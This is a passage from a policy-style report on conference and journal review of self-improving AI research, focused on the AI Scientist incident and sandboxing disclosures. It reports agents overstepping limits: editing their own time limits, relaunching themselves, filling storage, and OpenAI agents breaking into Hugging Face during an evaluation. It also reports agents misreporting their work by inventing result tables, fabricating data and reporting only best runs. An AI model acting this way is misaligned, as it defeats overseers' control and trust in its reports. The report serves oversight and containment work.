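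NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024) report later counts, but neither gives the number of rejections. The closest comparison outside machine learning conferences comes from the Association for Computational Linguistics' *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

| Venue and year | Papers flagged | Reported outcome on ethical grounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 received ethics reviews | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted | Computational Complexity |
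| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted | Bengio and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 of 10,858 (4.4%) | no total given | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) | no total given | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 958 of 17,491 (5.5%) | no total given | NeurIPS |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | none rejected, 5 conditionally accepted | ICLR |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | rejection recommended for 4 | ACL |

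The figures are not fully consistent. The 2022 ethics chairs counted 500 flagged papers (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*), 26 more than the conference reported a year later. The 2020 figure covers only papers with strong technical reviews, whereas in 2021 every flagged paper was eligible for ethics review. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) reports 21,575 submissions and 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flags.

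Rejection on ethical grounds is rare. At NeurIPS in 2021, the chance of it was about one in 9,000. An ethics flag is more likely to lead to extra discussion or a revised paper, and often leads to nothing. At ACL, only 75 of the 391 flagged papers needed a full ethics review.

Flags also depend heavily on who reads the paper. At NeurIPS in 2021, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one of their reviewers. That year the conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue at all in about a quarter of the papers that received two ethics reviews. If reviewers are this inconsistent about familiar subjects such as privacy and bias, we can't expect them to be reliable about an agent that edits its own limits.

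None of these reports has a category for self-improvement, so readers can't tell from them how many such papers reviewers flagged, if any.

### A separate flag for self-improving systems

A conference could add a box to its review form for papers on systems that modify themselves or carry out AI research. Reviewers would no longer have to choose between "Safety and security" and "Other," and the box would remind them to check for this kind of work. Changes to the NeurIPS form suggest that its design affects what reviewers record. In 2022, reviewers chose no area or "I don't know" for 118 of the 362 flagged main-track papers in the conference's later count. In 2023, NeurIPS made them choose an area, and flags for discrimination, bias and fairness rose from 47 to 122. Concern about bias may have grown that year, but the form probably caused some of the increase.

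A separate box would also help the organizers find suitable ethics reviewers. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS had expertise in discrimination, bias and fairness, and 34 in privacy and security. The list of expertise had no entry for containing AI systems. An algorithm matched papers to ethics reviewers by area, so a paper about a self-modifying agent could easily have gone to a reviewer who knew little about sandboxing. Bengio and colleagues recommended reconsidering the list, and participants in the 2022 process later asked for more categories so that the organizers could match reviewers to problems more accurately.

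Even if the checkbox rarely led to a rejection, it would give program chairs a yearly count. They could see whether authors were reporting more attempts to evade limits and whether the same weakness kept appearing in different harnesses. This would be a step toward regularly reading impact statements across the field, which might reveal how separate papers fit together.

The first objection is workload. In 2024, NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers for 958 flagged papers. If each paper had received two ethics reviews, as the conference intended in 2021, each reviewer would have averaged about five reviews, the most that NeurIPS asked of anyone in 2026. Another 300 flagged papers would have raised the total by almost a third. NeurIPS had more ethics reviewers in 2025 and could have handled more papers, but few of the additional reviewers are likely to specialize in agent security, and the main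 ethics review period in 2026 lasted only two weeks.

Many of the extra flags would also be useless. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers in 2022, and more than 112 flags came without explanation. At ACL Rolling Review, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a huge majority of flagged papers arrived without a justification. They warned reviewers not to flag a paper merely because it used human annotators or dealt with a sensitive topic. A box for self-improvement would encourage this mistake, since it would name a topic instead of something the authors had done wrong.

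Self-improvement research also has no clear boundary. If the box covered every kind of self-improvement, along with ordinary automated searches for better training settings, it would apply to a large share of current machine learning research, but it might apply to none if it covered only systems that develop their own successors without human help.

A flag could also discourage harmless work. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions, and the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% overall. The flags did not necessarily cause these differences, since some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them. But a doctoral student who saw those figures might well choose another subject. Alikhani and Prabhakaran say more generally that excessive flagging may hold back valuable research, and Luccioni and colleagues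 warn against burdening authors with rigid ethical protocols.

The worst effect might fall on honest authors. In the invented example, the reviewer knows about the time limit only because the team reported it. If that disclosure sends the paper to ethics review, the next team has a reason to leave out a similar one. NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers to reward authors for disclosing limitations, but a box triggered by disclosure would undermine that advice.

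These objections are strong against a flag for all self-improvement research, but much weaker against one that applied only when an agent could change its own code, limits or evaluator and the paper did not explain how the authors had contained it. Reviewers could check that condition without predicting the future of AI, and authors could avoid the flag by describing their containment measures. Organizers could also search submissions for likely cases, as NeurIPS did in 2021 and 2022 for papers on surveillance and biometric data. A search would miss papers that used unusual terms, but flagging would depend less on who reviewed each paper.

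Even the narrow flag may be more than most papers need. Alikhani and Prabhakaran advise reviewers who find a section missing to raise it in their review instead of requesting an ethics review, and ICML's area chairs can already ask authors for a better discussion without involving anyone else. A checklist question would make the omission easier to spot. The conference could ask whether the system could change its own code or limits, how the authors contained it, and whether it ever tried to exceed those limits. Every author would have to answer, so an answer alone would not single out a paper. Ethics reviewers could then concentrate on the few cases in which a containment measure had failed and the authors still planned to release the code. An author could lie to hide an incident, but a false answer would give the conference a clear reason to investigate after publication.

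## The AI Scientist's edited time limits and what its authors disclosed

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI, working with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, announced the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine learning research and writes the papers. The team volunteered that the system had sometimes tried to raise the time limit on its own experiments. Readers soon disagreed about whether it had evaded a restriction or had only edited the file that the team had told it to edit. The disclosure lacked the details needed to settle the question, so it helps show what such disclosures should include.

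### How the first version ran experiments

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-phase process that starts from a template, a small working experiment written by people, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. In the first phase, a language model proposes research ideas based on the template and discards any that are too close to papers it finds through Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. In the second, Aider, an open-source coding assistant that also runs on a language model, edits the experiment file to test an idea, and the harness runs the edited file. In the third, Aider writes up the results as a conference paper. Another model then reviews the paper according to the NeurIPS guidelines. The process cost less than $15 per paper.

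The dispute concerns the second phase. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the later Nature paper on the system, reports that the harness allowed each experiment 7,200 seconds (two hours). If an experiment crashed or ran out of time, the harness returned the error to Aider, which changed the code and tried again, up to four times.

Timeouts were therefore reported to Aider in the same way as bugs. Aider could respond by making the code faster or the experiment smaller. If the experiment file contained a time limit, Aider could also raise that limit, which took the least work.

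### What the team reported

The paper discusses these problems in a passage on safe code execution in the limitations and ethics section, about 19 pages into the 185-page document. The abstract does not mention them. One sentence in the description of the experiment phase says that the agent's freedom to edit code occasionally led to unexpected outcomes, and refers to the later section.

In one run, the agent added a command to the experiment file that launched the file again. Each copy launched another, and someone had to intervene by hand. In a second run, the agent edited the code to save a checkpoint, or snapshot of the model being trained, after every training update, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Lu and colleagues report that in "some cases," when experiments exceeded the time limit, the agent tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiment. It also occasionally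 imported unfamiliar Python libraries.

The authors wrote that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code" and advised other users to sandbox it strictly. They recommended running it in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, with limited storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar.

They also described some benefits of what they called the lack of guardrails. They had forgotten to create a results folder in one template, and in every run that produced a paper, the agent had noticed the error and fixed it. This is much the same behavior as extending the time limit, since in both cases the agent edited the code to get past something that stopped an experiment from finishing. The missing folder was a mistake and the time limit was deliberate, but an agent that sees only an error message may have no way to tell them apart.

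Sakana AI's announcement was shorter and more playful than the paper. Under the heading "Bloopers," the company described the relaunching script and the time limit but not the checkpoints or the libraries. It presented the time-limit edit as a single case, whereas the paper refers to several. It included screenshots of the two edits and said that the system had tried to improve its chances by "modifying and launching its own execution script!" According to the paper, the agent had put the relaunch command in the experiment file, but the announcement's wording gives the impression that it had rewritten the program that controlled it.

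### What the agent edited

Journalists initially repeated the company's wording. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (2024) preserves the headline and opening of the original Ars Technica report, which said that the system had begun "unexpectedly modifying its own code." Ars Technica then corrected the article. The revised version, Edwards's *Research AI system attempts to modify experiment code to extend runtime* (2024), says that the system attempted to modify its experiment code, and a note at the end explains that the headline was changed for clarity and accuracy. The correction must have come within weeks, because *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), published in August by NISO, a standards organization for libraries and publishers, quotes the new wording.

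Some commentators on AI risk went further than the press. The agent had used more computing time and storage and had launched copies of itself, which looked to them like a small example of instrumental convergence. This is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek resources and avoid restrictions, because both help with almost any goal. The commentators accepted that the incident was harmless in itself but valued it as an early warning.

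A reader who compared the screenshots with the released code concluded that the agent had only changed part of an experiment that the team had asked it to change, and had left its own program alone. In that code, the agent edits one file, which contains the experiment. A separate harness file, which the agent cannot change, runs the experiment and enforces the time limit. The screenshot shows an edit to the experiment file, close to some timing code that the released templates also contain.

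The prompts also mattered, because the released versions do not mention the time limit or explain that the experiment and the harness are separate. They tell the agent that "we will run" a certain command after each edit and that its change must use that command's format. An agent could easily misread this as an instruction to put the command in the file, which would produce a script that relaunches itself. This reading fits the agent's explanation that the edit would start the next experiment automatically.

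The same critic thought the terabyte of checkpoints was a poor example of an AI system acquiring resources, because the extra files wasted time and storage without helping the agent. The critic also argued that the agent could not have escaped from a sandbox, because there was none. Finally, the screenshots did not match any of the experiment logs the team had released, and the one about the time limit seemed to come from an earlier version of the code. A Slashdot commenter made a simpler version of the argument, calling a longer time limit the most brainless fix available and noting that nobody had told the model what it could not edit.

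The critics are right about the file. The 2024 paper says that the relaunch command was in the experiment file, and in the other screenshot the agent names the experiment file as the one it proposes to modify. Two of the system's creators, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior that includes the incident. A caption in it says that the relaunch command was "within the experiment script," but also refers to the AI Scientist's "own execution scripts."

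It is less clear whether the team used a sandbox. Dharna and colleagues quote the creators as saying they let the system run code "within a controlled sandbox," which seems to contradict the 2024 paper. Both could be true if the team ran the whole program on an isolated machine or in a container that was not part of the code. But any such sandbox must have had loose limits on processes and storage, because the team had to stop the copies by hand and found nearly a terabyte of checkpoints. Neither account describes the agent reaching anything outside a sandbox.

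The creators describe an attempt to extend the time limit but do not say whether it succeeded, so it is also unclear whether the agent gained any time. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent changed the limit from two hours to four. If the harness enforced a two-hour limit from outside the experiment file, as it does in the released code, the edit had no effect. If the only limit was in the experiment file, the edit could have doubled the time available.

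The released prompts suggest that nobody had told the agent to leave the limit alone, but an earlier version of the code might have included a warning, and outsiders cannot check without the logs. The critic asked the team for clarification on GitHub, which hosts the code. Dharna and colleagues set out to verify the historical accuracy of their anecdotes, but in their account they repeat the phrase about the execution script and do not respond to the objections about the prompts or the missing logs.

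The agent's motive matters less for safety than the dispute suggests. Junior programmers sometimes raise a time limit to make a failing test pass, usually because they have misunderstood what the test is for. An agent might do the same without any drive to acquire resources. Either way, the person running the experiment loses the limit, and the remedy is to enforce it where the agent cannot change it. Motive matters more for predicting how a stronger model would behave, but two screenshots are not enough evidence for such a prediction.

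### What a sandboxing disclosure should contain

The team could have answered most of the open questions in a few sentences. A usable disclosure should include the name of the file the agent changed and whether the agent had permission to change it. If the company's announcement had included these details, the first headline would probably have been different.

The disclosure should also list the limits on time, memory, storage and processes, and explain how the team enforced each one. Authors should say whether each attempt to exceed a limit worked. A failed attempt shows that the containment held, while a successful one may also have affected the results, since an experiment that ran for four hours is not directly comparable with one that ran for two.

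Readers need to know what the agent was told about the time limits, preferably in the exact words of the prompt. If an agent changes a time limit after being told not to, anyone who uses the same model has reason to worry. If the prompt didn't mention the limits, the fault may lie mainly with the harness, and its developers can correct it. Readers can't tell from the 2024 disclosure which of these happened, although the two cases call for different responses.

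Network access determines how serious some incidents are. A script that imports a library that isn't installed normally fails, but if the agent can download and install the library, it can end up running a stranger's code. In *On the Security of AI Scientist*, the blogger lucavauda recommends a list of approved libraries and automatic checks of generated code before it runs. Researchers should disclose whether they had measures like these and which sites their experiments could reach.

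Authors should report how many runs were affected, the total number of runs, and which model was involved. According to the README in *The AI Scientist*'s code repository, the team tried about 50 ideas for each combination of model and template, or about 600 ideas across four models and three templates. The system could plan up to five experiments per idea, so there may have been as many as 3,000 experiments, not counting repeated attempts. The phrase "some cases" could therefore refer to a few experiments or to hundreds.

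Lu and colleagues probably had the data to count the time-limit edits. They say that they stored a copy of every file when it was executed, so a simple search could have found most of the changes. For each template, they report by model how many ideas passed the experiment stage. In the language-modeling template, 94 of 208 ideas passed across all models. The same breakdown for time-limit edits would have shown whether one model made most of them.

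Along with the count, authors should publish at least one complete log, including the prompt, the edit, the output and what happened next. A screenshot of an edit leaves out the instructions that led to it. Authors may have good reason to withhold parts of a log that contain passwords or reveal a weakness in a sandbox other people use. If there is such a weakness, they could tell the sandbox's developers first and publish the details once it has been fixed, much as NeurIPS expects for security vulnerabilities.

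Finally, the disclosure should include what the team changed afterward and whether the problem came back. Lu and colleagues did this well for a different fault. Their early prompt required ablation studies, which test a method with parts removed, in every paper. When the agent had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. They reported that this requirement had caused the problem and said they had resolved it by telling the agent to include only results it had directly observed. They could have described the time-limit edits in the same way.

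The table compares the 2024 disclosure, meaning the passage in the paper and the company's announcement, with this list.

| Item | What the team disclosed in 2024 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| File changed | The paper names the experiment file for the relaunch; the announcement refers to the system's "own execution script" | Partial |
| Limits and how the team enforced them | A time limit and "minimal direct sandboxing," but not where the time limit was | Partial |
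| Whether each attempt worked | Yes for the relaunch and the checkpoints; unclear for the time limit | Partial |
| What the agent had been told | Nothing in either account; the released prompts do not mention the limit | Missing |
| Network access | Advice to restrict it, but not what access the experiments had | Missing |
| Number of runs affected | One each for the relaunch and the checkpoints; "some cases" for the time limit | Partial |
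| Logs | Two screenshots, which match none of the released logs | Partial |
| Fix | Advice to other users, but no account of what the team changed | Partial |

None of the eight items is complete. It would be unfair to blame the team for not meeting a standard that did not exist, especially since they openly described their weak containment in the paper. They also released enough code for outsiders to challenge their account, which outsiders could not do with a company that kept its code private.

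This incident shows that authors may have reason to exaggerate such behavior, although conference organizers usually worry that they will hide it. A system that cleverly evades its limits sounds more capable than one that misreads a confusing prompt, and Sakana AI described the incident in a product announcement. A fixed list of questions would make both concealment and exaggeration harder. Most of the answers would fit in half a page of an appendix, but counting the affected runs would take more work, particularly for teams that had not kept copies of every edited file.

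### Containment in later versions

The harness in the released code enforces a useful time limit, but the limit is not a sandbox. It may not stop every copy that an experiment has launched, and it does not restrict storage or internet access.

The README file for *The AI Scientist* warns that the program runs code written by a language model and may use dangerous packages, access the web or start new processes. The team asks users to run the program in a container and restrict its web access. The team does not provide its own container but includes one contributed by a user, which the README says "may assist" with this. The sample command for starting the container sets no limits on memory, storage or network access.

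The harness needs to contact the company that hosts the language model, so the network can't be cut off completely. A safer arrangement would put the harness and the experiments in separate containers and disconnect only the experiments. This would also keep the user's access key for the language model away from the code the model writes, whereas the sample command puts the key in the same container as everything else.

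In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the templates, so a language model writes the whole experiment, and they ran several experiments at once. They write that the generated code is "immediately executed in a Python interpreter," and do not mention a container when describing this process. The system also downloads datasets from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, so users cannot simply disconnect the experiments from the internet.

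The system also suggests making experiments in the main research stage more complex if they finish well within their time limit. This is a sensible way to use a fixed budget, but it brings experiments closer to the limit and may cause more of them to exceed it. Yamada and colleagues could have helped readers judge whether this happened by reporting how often experiments ran out of time and what the agent did next.

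The Nature paper gives the limits more precisely, as two hours per experiment in the version with templates and one hour in the version without them. Its main text and methods section do not mention a sandbox or the 2024 edits, though Lu and colleagues may have used a sandbox without reporting it. Some of the same researchers included a safety section in their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the omission does not reflect a general reluctance to discuss safety.

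NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and TMLR do not require authors to disclose sandboxing, although ICLR's general duty to report signs of system risks could cover an incident like this one. Nature evidently did not require the body of the 2026 paper to describe containment, even though the system's best-known failure was a containment problem. To learn what happened, readers must rely on a passage in a preprint, a company announcement and a retelling that partly contradicts them.

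All three accounts come at least partly from the system's creators. By contrast, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR published its own investigation. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and examined why, so the public did not have to depend on OpenAI for the scale of the incident or its explanation.

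## The AI Scientist's papers at an ICLR workshop and in Nature

In 2025, the team behind the AI Scientist submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop, with the organizers' permission and a promise to withdraw them afterward. In March 2026, Nature published the team's paper about the system. The people involved thought hard about how to handle papers written by a machine but gave much less attention, at least in public, to the consequences of publishing a system that automates machine learning research.

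### The workshop trial

The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, is for papers about the limits of deep learning, including ideas that failed to work as hoped. Lu and colleagues submitted three generated papers, out of 43 that the workshop reviewed. The ICLR leadership and the workshop's organizers had agreed to the trial, and the University of British Columbia's Behavioral Research Ethics Board had approved it. The board was involved because the peer reviewers were human subjects. Sakana AI wrote in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the team settled on three papers after talking to the organizers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

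The reviewers knew that a few submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be machine-written. Yamada and colleagues also write that reviewers learned of the experiment only after peer review, which seems to contradict this. Presumably the reviewers received a general warning first and the details later.

Two of the papers scored too low for acceptance. The third scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The workshop accepted 70% of papers that year, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%.

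The third paper never received a final decision because the team planned to withdraw it, so the organizers skipped the meta-review, in which they would have weighed the reviews and decided. Sakana AI acknowledged at the time that the organizers could in theory have rejected it. In the Nature paper, Lu and colleagues report that the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it. That is good evidence that the paper met the workshop's standard, but it is not an acceptance. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* nonetheless counts one of the three papers as accepted. Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning quoted by Sachs (2026) in *AI researchers are coming*, pointed out that not all scientists regard a workshop paper of this kind as truly peer-reviewed.

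The bar for acceptance was also low. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in about 97% of the time, and on average about two would. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could match the result, but might need a whole semester to produce a first workshop paper. The AI Scientist took at most 15 hours, and Jeff Clune, one of its creators, put the cost at around $140.

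### What the reviewers missed

The accepted paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts by penalizing large changes in the network's internal representation from one step of the input to the next during training. In tests on artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made the results worse. The workshop was well suited to a failed method, so some people might say that the team had picked an easy target. Sakana AI anticipated this criticism and correctly argued that science needs more places to publish negative results, but that doesn't make acceptance at this workshop a harder test.

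Yamada and colleagues checked the code after the system had written the paper and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A test should use problems the network has not seen, so an overlap this large could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap. The main text of the Nature paper lists errors in experimental implementation among the system's common failures, but does not give the 57% figure.

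The reviewers also had trouble with the text. The penalty applied to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input symbol, but the team worried that readers would think it applied to the network's hidden states, which carry information from one step to the next. One reviewer, who gave the paper a 7 and was fairly confident in the assessment, made this mistake when describing the method. Another gave it a 6 but chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The third reviewer did not respond when the team asked to publish the review.

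Human authors make such mistakes too, and reviewers miss them. But the trial is weak evidence that the system could do sound research on its own, because the reviewers judged the papers and had little chance of discovering how the experiments had gone. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues looked more closely at the AI Scientist-v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory. According to Library Learning Space, they found after a lot of detective work that both systems made up data and ran experiments several times but reported only the best outcome.

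### How people selected the papers

Yamada and colleagues report that the system first proposed about 20 ideas based on the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to encourage applications in fields such as agriculture and finance, and the system proposed about 20 more. People chose three of these ideas. The system carried out each idea several times from different random starting points, and people picked the best paper for each. They did not edit the ideas, the code or the text.

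In the Nature paper, Lu and colleagues say they selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They checked whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. They argue that the system would have produced the same three papers without this selection, along with many others, at a greater total cost. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit.

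This is a fair answer to the suspicion that people secretly wrote the papers, but it is less convincing as a claim about what the system can do alone. Checking that code matches the paper's description is part of research, and incorrect implementation is one of the failures that the team found most often. Picking the best of several runs also hides the failures. Neither account gives the number of complete papers that people read and discarded, so readers can't work out how often the system produces an acceptable one. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could succeed at least once, and left the success rate for later work.

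For the workshop, people decided which of the system's outputs to keep. UBC's press office left out this qualification in *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), which describes the system as carrying out a research experiment from beginning to end without human assistance. An author who writes "fully automated" should say who chose the outputs and how many they rejected, because a loop that needs a person to pick out the good results is far from one that can run unattended.

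### Withdrawal and its critics

The team had decided to withdraw the papers whatever the reviewers said. Lu and colleagues explain that they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it. Their reason was unrelated to any danger in the papers themselves.

The withdrawal kept the papers out of the workshop's official record and off the public forum of OpenReview, the site that handled the reviews. Readers can still see them, because the team posted all three on GitHub with its own critical comments, and the successful one appears in full in the supplement to the Nature paper. This was reasonable, since it let outsiders examine the evidence, but it means the trial was not an example of withholding research in the sense that matters for hazardous methods. In April 2025, the team also released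 the code of the system that wrote the papers.

Some objections concern the work asked of reviewers. The blog Idle Words (2025) proposes as a rule of thumb that reviewing a paper should take no more work than writing it. A system that writes papers overnight will nearly always break that rule. The team was right to ask first, and three papers submitted with everyone's consent made little extra work for the workshop. The worry is that imitators will submit papers without asking.

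Other AI-generated papers had already passed peer review. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system built by the Autoscience Institute, without knowing that they were an AI system's work. Another company, Intology, announced that its system Zochi had passed peer review for the main proceedings of a large computational linguistics conference, a higher bar than a workshop, although people had verified the results and corresponded with the reviewers. The AI Scientist's team set a good example of how to run a trial by declining to set a precedent, but it could not stop others from setting one.

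### Nature's decision to publish

Nature received the team's paper on July 8, 2025, accepted it just over seven months later, on February 11, 2026, and published it online on March 25. Nature thanked three reviewers by name (Lu Chen, Julian Togelius and Kai Yu) and others who stayed anonymous, and made the reviewers' reports available.

Nature's editors could not have kept the method private by rejecting the paper. The code for the first version had been public since 2024, and the second version's code had come out three months before Nature received the paper. Both carry the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Accepting the paper gave the authors the prestige of Nature and readers a reviewed account of the system, and the editors had a chance to ask for improvements to that account.

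In the article's new experiments, Lu and colleagues ran the system with a range of language models and had an automated reviewer, also a language model, score the papers. Papers from newer models scored higher, as did papers on which the system had spent more computing power. These results depend on the reviewer's accuracy. Measured against actual ICLR decisions, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66% to 69%, about the same as that of human reviewers in a NeurIPS experiment. But it would have accepted 52% of the papers rejected from ICLR 2025, compared with a figure of 17% for the human reviewers at NeurIPS. Its balanced accuracy was still similar to theirs because it rejected fewer good papers. Such leniency may be acceptable for ranking batches of papers, but it would be risky in the evaluator of a self-improvement loop.

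Maria Liakata, a professor at Queen Mary University of London who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the approach lacked real novelty. Clune himself described the generated papers as "okay but not great." However, the study used models from 2025 or earlier, and the same harness would probably do better with a current model.

Nature's editorial *AI scientists are changing research* (2026) responds to the argument that AI merely shifts human effort to other skills, as the calculator did, by saying that nobody had to worry about a calculator giving a wrong answer. For that reason, the editors wrote, Nature requires authors to disclose their use of language models and does not accept a model as an author. When a model contributes to the creative part of a study, the journal also encourages researchers to submit transcripts of the prompts and responses, much as they would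 submit data.

Transcripts of the affected runs could have settled much of the argument over the AI Scientist's time limits. But Nature only encourages authors to supply transcripts, and authors have the most reason to withhold embarrassing ones.

Lu and colleagues warn in the article that automated research could overwhelm peer review, inflate people's credentials, reuse ideas without credit, put scientists out of work, and involve unethical or dangerous experiments. They also call for research on keeping open-ended AI safe and aligned with human values. They do not discuss whether a system for doing machine learning research might help to build its own successors. The term "self-improving" appears only in the reference list, in the title of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which they cite as an example of AI that codes experiments.

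The omission is defensible because The AI Scientist does not train the language models it runs on, and nothing in its three workshop papers would have made those models better. A long passage on runaway improvement would also have looked far-fetched beside a failed experiment on arithmetic. But the authors did predict that later versions would be much more capable and that science could accelerate dramatically. Their company, Sakana AI, was also aware of the connection to self-improvement, since it ended its 2025 announcement by inviting job applications with the question "Want to make the AI that improves AI?"

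Commentators, too, mostly worried about other things. Sachs describes the work of the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett, who expect a "monoculture of science," in which researchers favor the questions that AI handles best. The computer scientist Iryna Gurevych considered excessive trust in AI's results the greatest risk. According to *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* (2026), Nature published three more papers on AI scientists in May 2026, together with an editorial and a comment piece that criticized the whole project.

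### Dual-use rules at Nature's publisher

Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, has a policy for its Springer journals on dual-use research, which is work that people can use for both good and harm. *Dual Use Research of Concern* lets editors consult experts or require a separate peer review of the dual-use risk when someone could directly misapply a manuscript to threaten public health, safety, security or the environment. Editors decline to publish if the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit, and they can correct, retract or remove a published paper. The publisher expects this to happen very rarely.

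The policy mentions biological, nuclear and chemical threats but is not limited to them, so an editor could apply it to software. The AI Scientist would almost certainly have passed a review under it. A reader cannot cause a disaster by directly misapplying a system that writes mediocre machine learning papers, and because the code was already public, publication in Nature added little risk.

A more capable self-improvement method might pass the test even if it were dangerous, because the test covers only direct misuse of a single manuscript. That scope suits a paper containing the recipe for a toxin. But the test would miss a flaw that compounds when a well-meaning user applies the method, or a danger that arises only from several papers together.

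A less prominent clause in the policy would be easier to adapt. When a study reports material that could cause harm outside the laboratory, *Dual Use Research of Concern* tells authors to describe appropriate containment procedures, such as biosafety measures. An equivalent clause for agents that run their own code would require authors to describe their sandboxing. Biologists already routinely answer similar questions about containment.

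Publishers show little sign of planning this. The World Health Organization brought journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher together in September 2025 to discuss dual-use research, but they dealt with the life sciences, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*.

### Rules on machine-written papers

Venues have been quicker to set rules on authorship. NeurIPS and Nature do not accept AI systems as authors. An author has to answer for the paper's mistakes, and an AI system cannot meaningfully do that.

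ICLR has concentrated on disclosure. It announced that its 2026 conference would reject, without full review, papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it. It treated invented references as Code of Ethics violations by the submitters. Organizers used detection software to find suspicious papers, but acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence. Yanan Sui, that year's senior workshop chair, told Scientific American that the main conference did not allow purely AI-written papers, and admitted that venues usually lack reliable ways to detect them.

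For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use, which does not count toward the page limit. Authors must say whether they used AI to propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods, help with proofs or interpret results, among other tasks. For drafting text, searching the literature and editing code, ICLR only recommends disclosure. Authors will probably disagree about when editing code becomes implementing a method. The policy allows AI to do any number of these tasks, as long as people take responsibility for the result.

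Mandatory disclosure could lead reviewers to mark down a paper because a machine wrote it. The 2025 trial avoided this problem because the workshop's reviewers did not know which papers were machine-written. Sakana AI raised the problem itself, asking whether reviewers should judge the science first and learn its origin later. A conference could do that by collecting the disclosure on the submission form and revealing it after the decision, but ICLR asks for it in the paper as well. Sakana AI watermarks every paper that the system generates and recommends that others do the same.

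A few venues invite machine-written work. Agents4Science, a conference run from Stanford University, asked for papers by AI systems and had AI systems review them. According to *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), three different AI reviewers assessed each of the 315 papers, people also reviewed some of them, and the organizers put the papers and reviews online. Authors there have no reason to hide what the machine did, and human reviewers at other venues don't have to assess these papers. Researchers can also study the public collection for faults typical of machine-written papers. By contrast, ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement banned AI-generated papers.

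### Who wrote a paper and what it enables

Authorship rules deal with credit, accountability and the large number of weak submissions, so they would not have helped anyone decide whether to publish the AI Scientist. The workshop paper broke the convention that people write papers, but it was harmless, since it contained only a training trick that didn't work. The Nature paper followed the convention, since people wrote it and took responsibility for it, but it gives the download location of a system that can run machine learning experiments around the clock.

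The same gap appears in ICLR's new statement. Suppose the university team in the earlier invented example, whose agent tried to extend its own time limit, submitted its paper to ICLR in 2027. The authors would have to disclose any help they had from AI in designing the study or interpreting its results. They could do this fully and honestly without mentioning the agent's attempt, because the statement covers how the authors used AI to produce the paper, not how the agent they studied behaved.

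What a method enables can also change after publication. Lu and colleagues found that the release date of the underlying model accounted for about half of the variation in the scores of their system's papers. Anyone who downloads the harness today and connects it to a current model may therefore have a stronger system than the one the workshop's reviewers and Nature's editors considered. To judge such a method, a venue would have to ask how its results vary with the underlying model and what would happen with a much better one. Lu and colleagues published the data needed to answer the first question, but presented it as evidence of progress.

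Disclosure of AI use could still be informative across a whole conference. ICLR hopes the statements will show the community how AI is changing research. Each year, the organizers could count the papers in which AI had proposed the hypotheses or interpreted the results. A steep rise would be a sign that AI was taking over the research that produces its successors. The count would miss research that companies do not publish, and it would depend on authors being truthful about work that reviewers cannot easily check.

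## The Darwin Gödel Machine: publishing an agent that rewrites its own code

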